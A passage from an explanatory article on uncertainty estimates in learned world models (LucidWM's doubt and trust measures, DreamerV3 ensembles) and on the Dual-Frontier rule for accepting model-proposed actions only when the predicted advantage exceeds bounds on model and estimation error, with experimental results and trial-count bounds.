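The other test avoids this problem by using the AUROC. An agent explored a maze that included a room sealed off during training. LucidWM's doubt distinguished images of the new room from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96, depending on the world model. Disagreement among three separately trained DreamerV3 models had an AUROC of 0.21, meaning it was usually lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze. The new room's walls looked like walls the models had been trained on.

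A third experiment tested whether trust identifies the imagined steps with the largest errors. Overall, discarding the deepest fifth of steps reduced the average error about as much as discarding the fifth with the lowest trust, so much of what trust measures is the length of the rollout. But when Wen and colleagues compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by trust removed 11.0% of the error, averaged over ten runs. Discarding by doubt about the single step removed 6.8%, and discarding by entropy removed 3.6%.

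They also tested the doubt as an alarm for falls in a simulated running cheetah. It crossed the alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls, with a median warning of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions gave no warning before any of the falls. To judge how useful the alarm is, an engineer would also need to know how often it went off when no fall followed.

In another demonstration, an agent had to reach a goal in a maze after someone repainted part of a dead end. With the same weights and random seed, the agent took 362 steps when it ignored its uncertainty and 190 when it turned back after three uncertain images in a row. This is a single pair of runs, and the layout favoured turning back. The repainting had not moved any walls, so if the goal had been in the repainted area, the same rule would have steered the agent away from it.

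A larger test in Crafter, a survival game, gave a more modest benefit. At each step, the agent imagined eight futures and chose the one with the highest score. Over 50 random seeds, weighting the imagined rewards by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps.

### When a small error changes the choice

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a rollout needs only to be accurate enough for the choice the agent faces. Suppose route A succeeds 50% of the time and route B 49%, but the model predicts 50% and 51%. An error of two percentage points in one prediction makes the agent take the worse route. However accurate a model is, two options can be close enough for its remaining error to reverse their order. But a model could get the colour of the ceiling wrong in every prediction without affecting any choice of route.

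*Dual-Frontier* gives the agent a default behaviour and lets the world model support an alternative. The agent accepts the alternative only if

predicted advantage − bound on model error − estimation error > 0

The estimation error comes from averaging a limited number of imagined rollouts. If the error bound for the two routes is 2 percentage points, the agent ignores route B's predicted advantage of 1 point and stays on route A. It would switch if B's predicted advantage were 10 points and the estimation error were 3.

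The bound has to cover whole trajectories. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 1 percentage point. Zhu and colleagues show that the predicted return over H steps can then be wrong by up to 0.01 × H(H − 1)/2, which is 1.9 for 20 steps and 12.25 for 50. The predicted difference in return between two plans can be wrong by twice as much. This bound always grows with the length of the rollout, while disagreement about a single step does not always grow.

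If no such limit on the one-step error is available, the agent can use conformal calibration to set the bound from past choices whose true advantage it has learned. The calibration can start from the spread across passes. If the spread is small for many wrong rollouts, calibration raises the bound for every choice, and the agent rejects more good proposals.

The guarantee covers all proposals together, not only the accepted ones. If the probability that a proposal is both harmful and accepted is at most 5%, and the agent accepts 10% of all proposals, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful.

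Zhu and colleagues tested the rule in two settings, neither of which used a BNN. The first was a set of small simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions. An agent that accepted every proposal with a positive predicted advantage made a harmful choice in 5.10% of 11,520 cases, and the rule reduced this to 0.30%. The second setting used language models that call software tools, with another language model as the world model. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 63% of tasks on its own, 51% when it accepted every revision the world model proposed, and 92% with the rule. It completed 80% with a different rule based on agreement among the world model's outputs.

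### What the real checks cost

Ordinary experience can't always supply the evidence for the bound. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut never works, the agent never takes it, and a thousand more trips along the usual route match the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues prove that no amount of such data can reveal whether lost reward is due to the model or to the agent's way of choosing, so someone has to try the action the agent avoids.

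An agent needs more trials when the options are closer. Suppose it needs to know whether a new action succeeds 60% or 40% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case. Zhu and colleagues derive a lower bound showing that this takes at least 17 trials. Telling 51% from 49% takes at least about 1,660, because a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many trials. Their experiments matched this inverse-square relationship.

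Reusing the evidence can greatly reduce the number of trials needed per decision. In one simulated example, a single check of all eight combinations of state and action took 664 trials and covered 200 later decisions. Repeating the check before each decision, to the same standard, would have taken 350,400 trials. This reduction depends on the world being small enough to test completely and on its dynamics staying the same. With few trials, it's possible that no prediction will pass the strict form of the rule. The warehouse robot could not test every combination of floor, load and speed, and it would have to drive onto the wet ramp to check its prediction there.
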